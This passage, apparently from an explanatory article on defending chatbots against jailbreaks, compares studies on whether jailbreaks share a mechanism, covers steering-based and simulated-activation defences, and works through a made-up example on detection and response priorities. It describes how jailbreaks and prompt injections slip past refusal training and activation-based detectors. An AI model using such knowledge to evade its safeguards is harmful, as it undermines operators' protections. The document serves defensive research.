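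Some of these results could have a simpler explanation. Pushing a model's activations far enough towards refusal should stop any jailbreak, however it works, so the vector for one type of jailbreak could block another type even if the two have little in common. The same objection applies to Yu and colleagues' experiment with resetting the refusal feature. The similar changes that different attacks cause are better evidence of a shared effect, because measuring them doesn't involve pushing the activations in any direction.

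Subtracting the vectors also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, by up to 5 percentage points on most models and by 16 on one. The researchers suggest that more careful tuning could reduce this loss.

#### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. On known methods, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five models and more than 80% accurate for three.

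The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. On four of the five models, average accuracy was roughly 40% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. It stayed well above chance only on the fifth, Ministral. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different features of the model, though they don't rule out shared features that their probes failed to find.

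Accuracy may exaggerate the probes' failure on left-out methods. The tests appear to include all 300 attempts per method, and methods differ greatly in how often they succeed. If 10% of a left-out method's attempts succeed, a probe that predicts success every time would be 10% accurate, even if it gave the successful attempts the highest scores. An AUC for each left-out method would show whether the probes had learned nothing useful or only needed a different threshold.

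Both sides may also be right, because they ask different questions. Ball and colleagues measure what changes when someone adds a jailbreak to a request, whereas Kirch and colleagues look for what distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones. It could be that most jailbreaks make a request appear less harmful, but features specific to each method determine which attempts succeed. This would also explain why the jailbreaks that most reduce apparent harm aren't the most successful.

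Kirch and colleagues' result is mainly evidence that detectors that read activations may not recognise a new attack method. It is weaker evidence against training the chatbot to refuse without its usual signal. All three studies used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far either conclusion applies to today's strongest models.

#### Simulating many effects instead of one

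If jailbreaks work in several ways, training against one direction leaves gaps. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) presents a defence that simulates a variety of jailbroken activations without using any known jailbreak. It has two alternating parts:

- The first part starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses. It looks for directions in which they could move, and follows these to produce activations like those of a jailbroken model.
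- The second part trains a steering mechanism that pushes such activations back to where the model refuses, while leaving those of harmless requests unchanged.

In tests on three language models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the range of real jailbreaks, which may explain why the defence improved. The approach depends on new jailbreaks producing activations similar to the simulated ones, though jailbreaks need not all share one mechanism. The results against six established families are encouraging, but a new family could still produce activations outside the simulated range.

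Steering can also make a model less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues) reports that steering vectors consistently affect how often jailbreaks succeed, especially simple template-based ones. A team that adds steering should therefore repeat its old jailbreak tests as well as try new attacks.

All these defences require access to the chatbot's activations, which customers using a company's model over the internet usually don't have. They also depend on the model recognising harmful requests. A hate-speech filter has no refusals to protect, and a prompt injection that tells an agent to forward an email may contain nothing that looks harmful.

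### A worked choice

Suppose a team runs its chatbot behind a detector that catches 95% of new variants of known jailbreaks but only 40% of new kinds of jailbreak. All numbers in this example are made up.

The team should first check whether the detector scores the missed jailbreaks higher than most harmless prompts. If it does, a lower threshold may be enough. Here it doesn't, so the detector has to learn to tell these jailbreaks apart from harmless prompts.

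The expected number of successful attacks per new kind, before the team fixes the detector, is about

$$H=(1-f)\,n\,m\,s\,(d+r) .$$

Here $f$ is the share of new kinds of attack that the team finds and fixes in advance, and $n$ is the number of attempts per day. The detector misses a share $m$ of these attempts, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to a share $s$ of the missed attempts. The team takes $d$ days to notice the attack and another $r$ days to fix the detector.

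The team currently finds no new kinds of attack in advance. Each new kind brings 100 attempts a day. The detector misses 60% of them, and half of those succeed, so 30 attempts succeed each day. The team takes 10 days to notice the new kind and another 5 to retrain the detector.

| Change | Successful attacks per new kind |
|---|---|
| None | 450 |
| Find a quarter of new kinds in advance | 338 |
| Retrain in 2 days instead of 5 | 360 |
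| Train the chatbot so that half as many missed attacks succeed | 225 |
| Notice after 2 days instead of 10 | 210 |
| Notice after 2 days and train the chatbot | 105 |

The team should first work on noticing new attacks sooner, since most of the delay comes before anyone notices them. Faster retraining would save little time, because it can't begin until someone knows there is a problem. The existing detector misses new kinds of attack, so the team needs a check on the chatbot's answers, such as Piet and colleagues' active monitoring, and a way for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

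Before relying on rapid response, the team should test it on a known kind of attack. The team leaves that kind out of training, measures how many of those attacks the detector catches, and then retrains the detector with one, five and 25 examples. If a few examples bring the detection rate close to 95% without many new false alarms, rapid response is a sound choice. If even 25 make little difference, the detector may lack the information it needs, as Dinan and colleagues' single-message classifier did when the attacks moved to conversations. In that case, the solution is to change what the detector reads.

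Training the chatbot comes next, because it also reduces the damage done before anyone notices an attack. The team should compare this training with ordinary refusal training, which is simpler and may work nearly as well against human-written jailbreaks. The test should include several languages and harmless requests that sound risky.

Searching in advance for new kinds of attack is the hardest investment to justify, because there is no good estimate of $f$, the share of future attacks that a search would find. Lal and colleagues' 5% doesn't measure $f$, since it is the share of generated comments that were both successful and of the held-out type. The team can start with a small search and keep a dated list of the kinds of attack it produces. If the team checks each new kind of real attack against the list, it will have its own estimate of $f$ after a year or two.

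These priorities change if one successful attack can cause serious harm. At 30 successes a day, an attack succeeds about once an hour, so noticing after two days would be far too late. The team would have to do its searching and training before launch, and limit what a successful attack can achieve, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment the chatbot makes.
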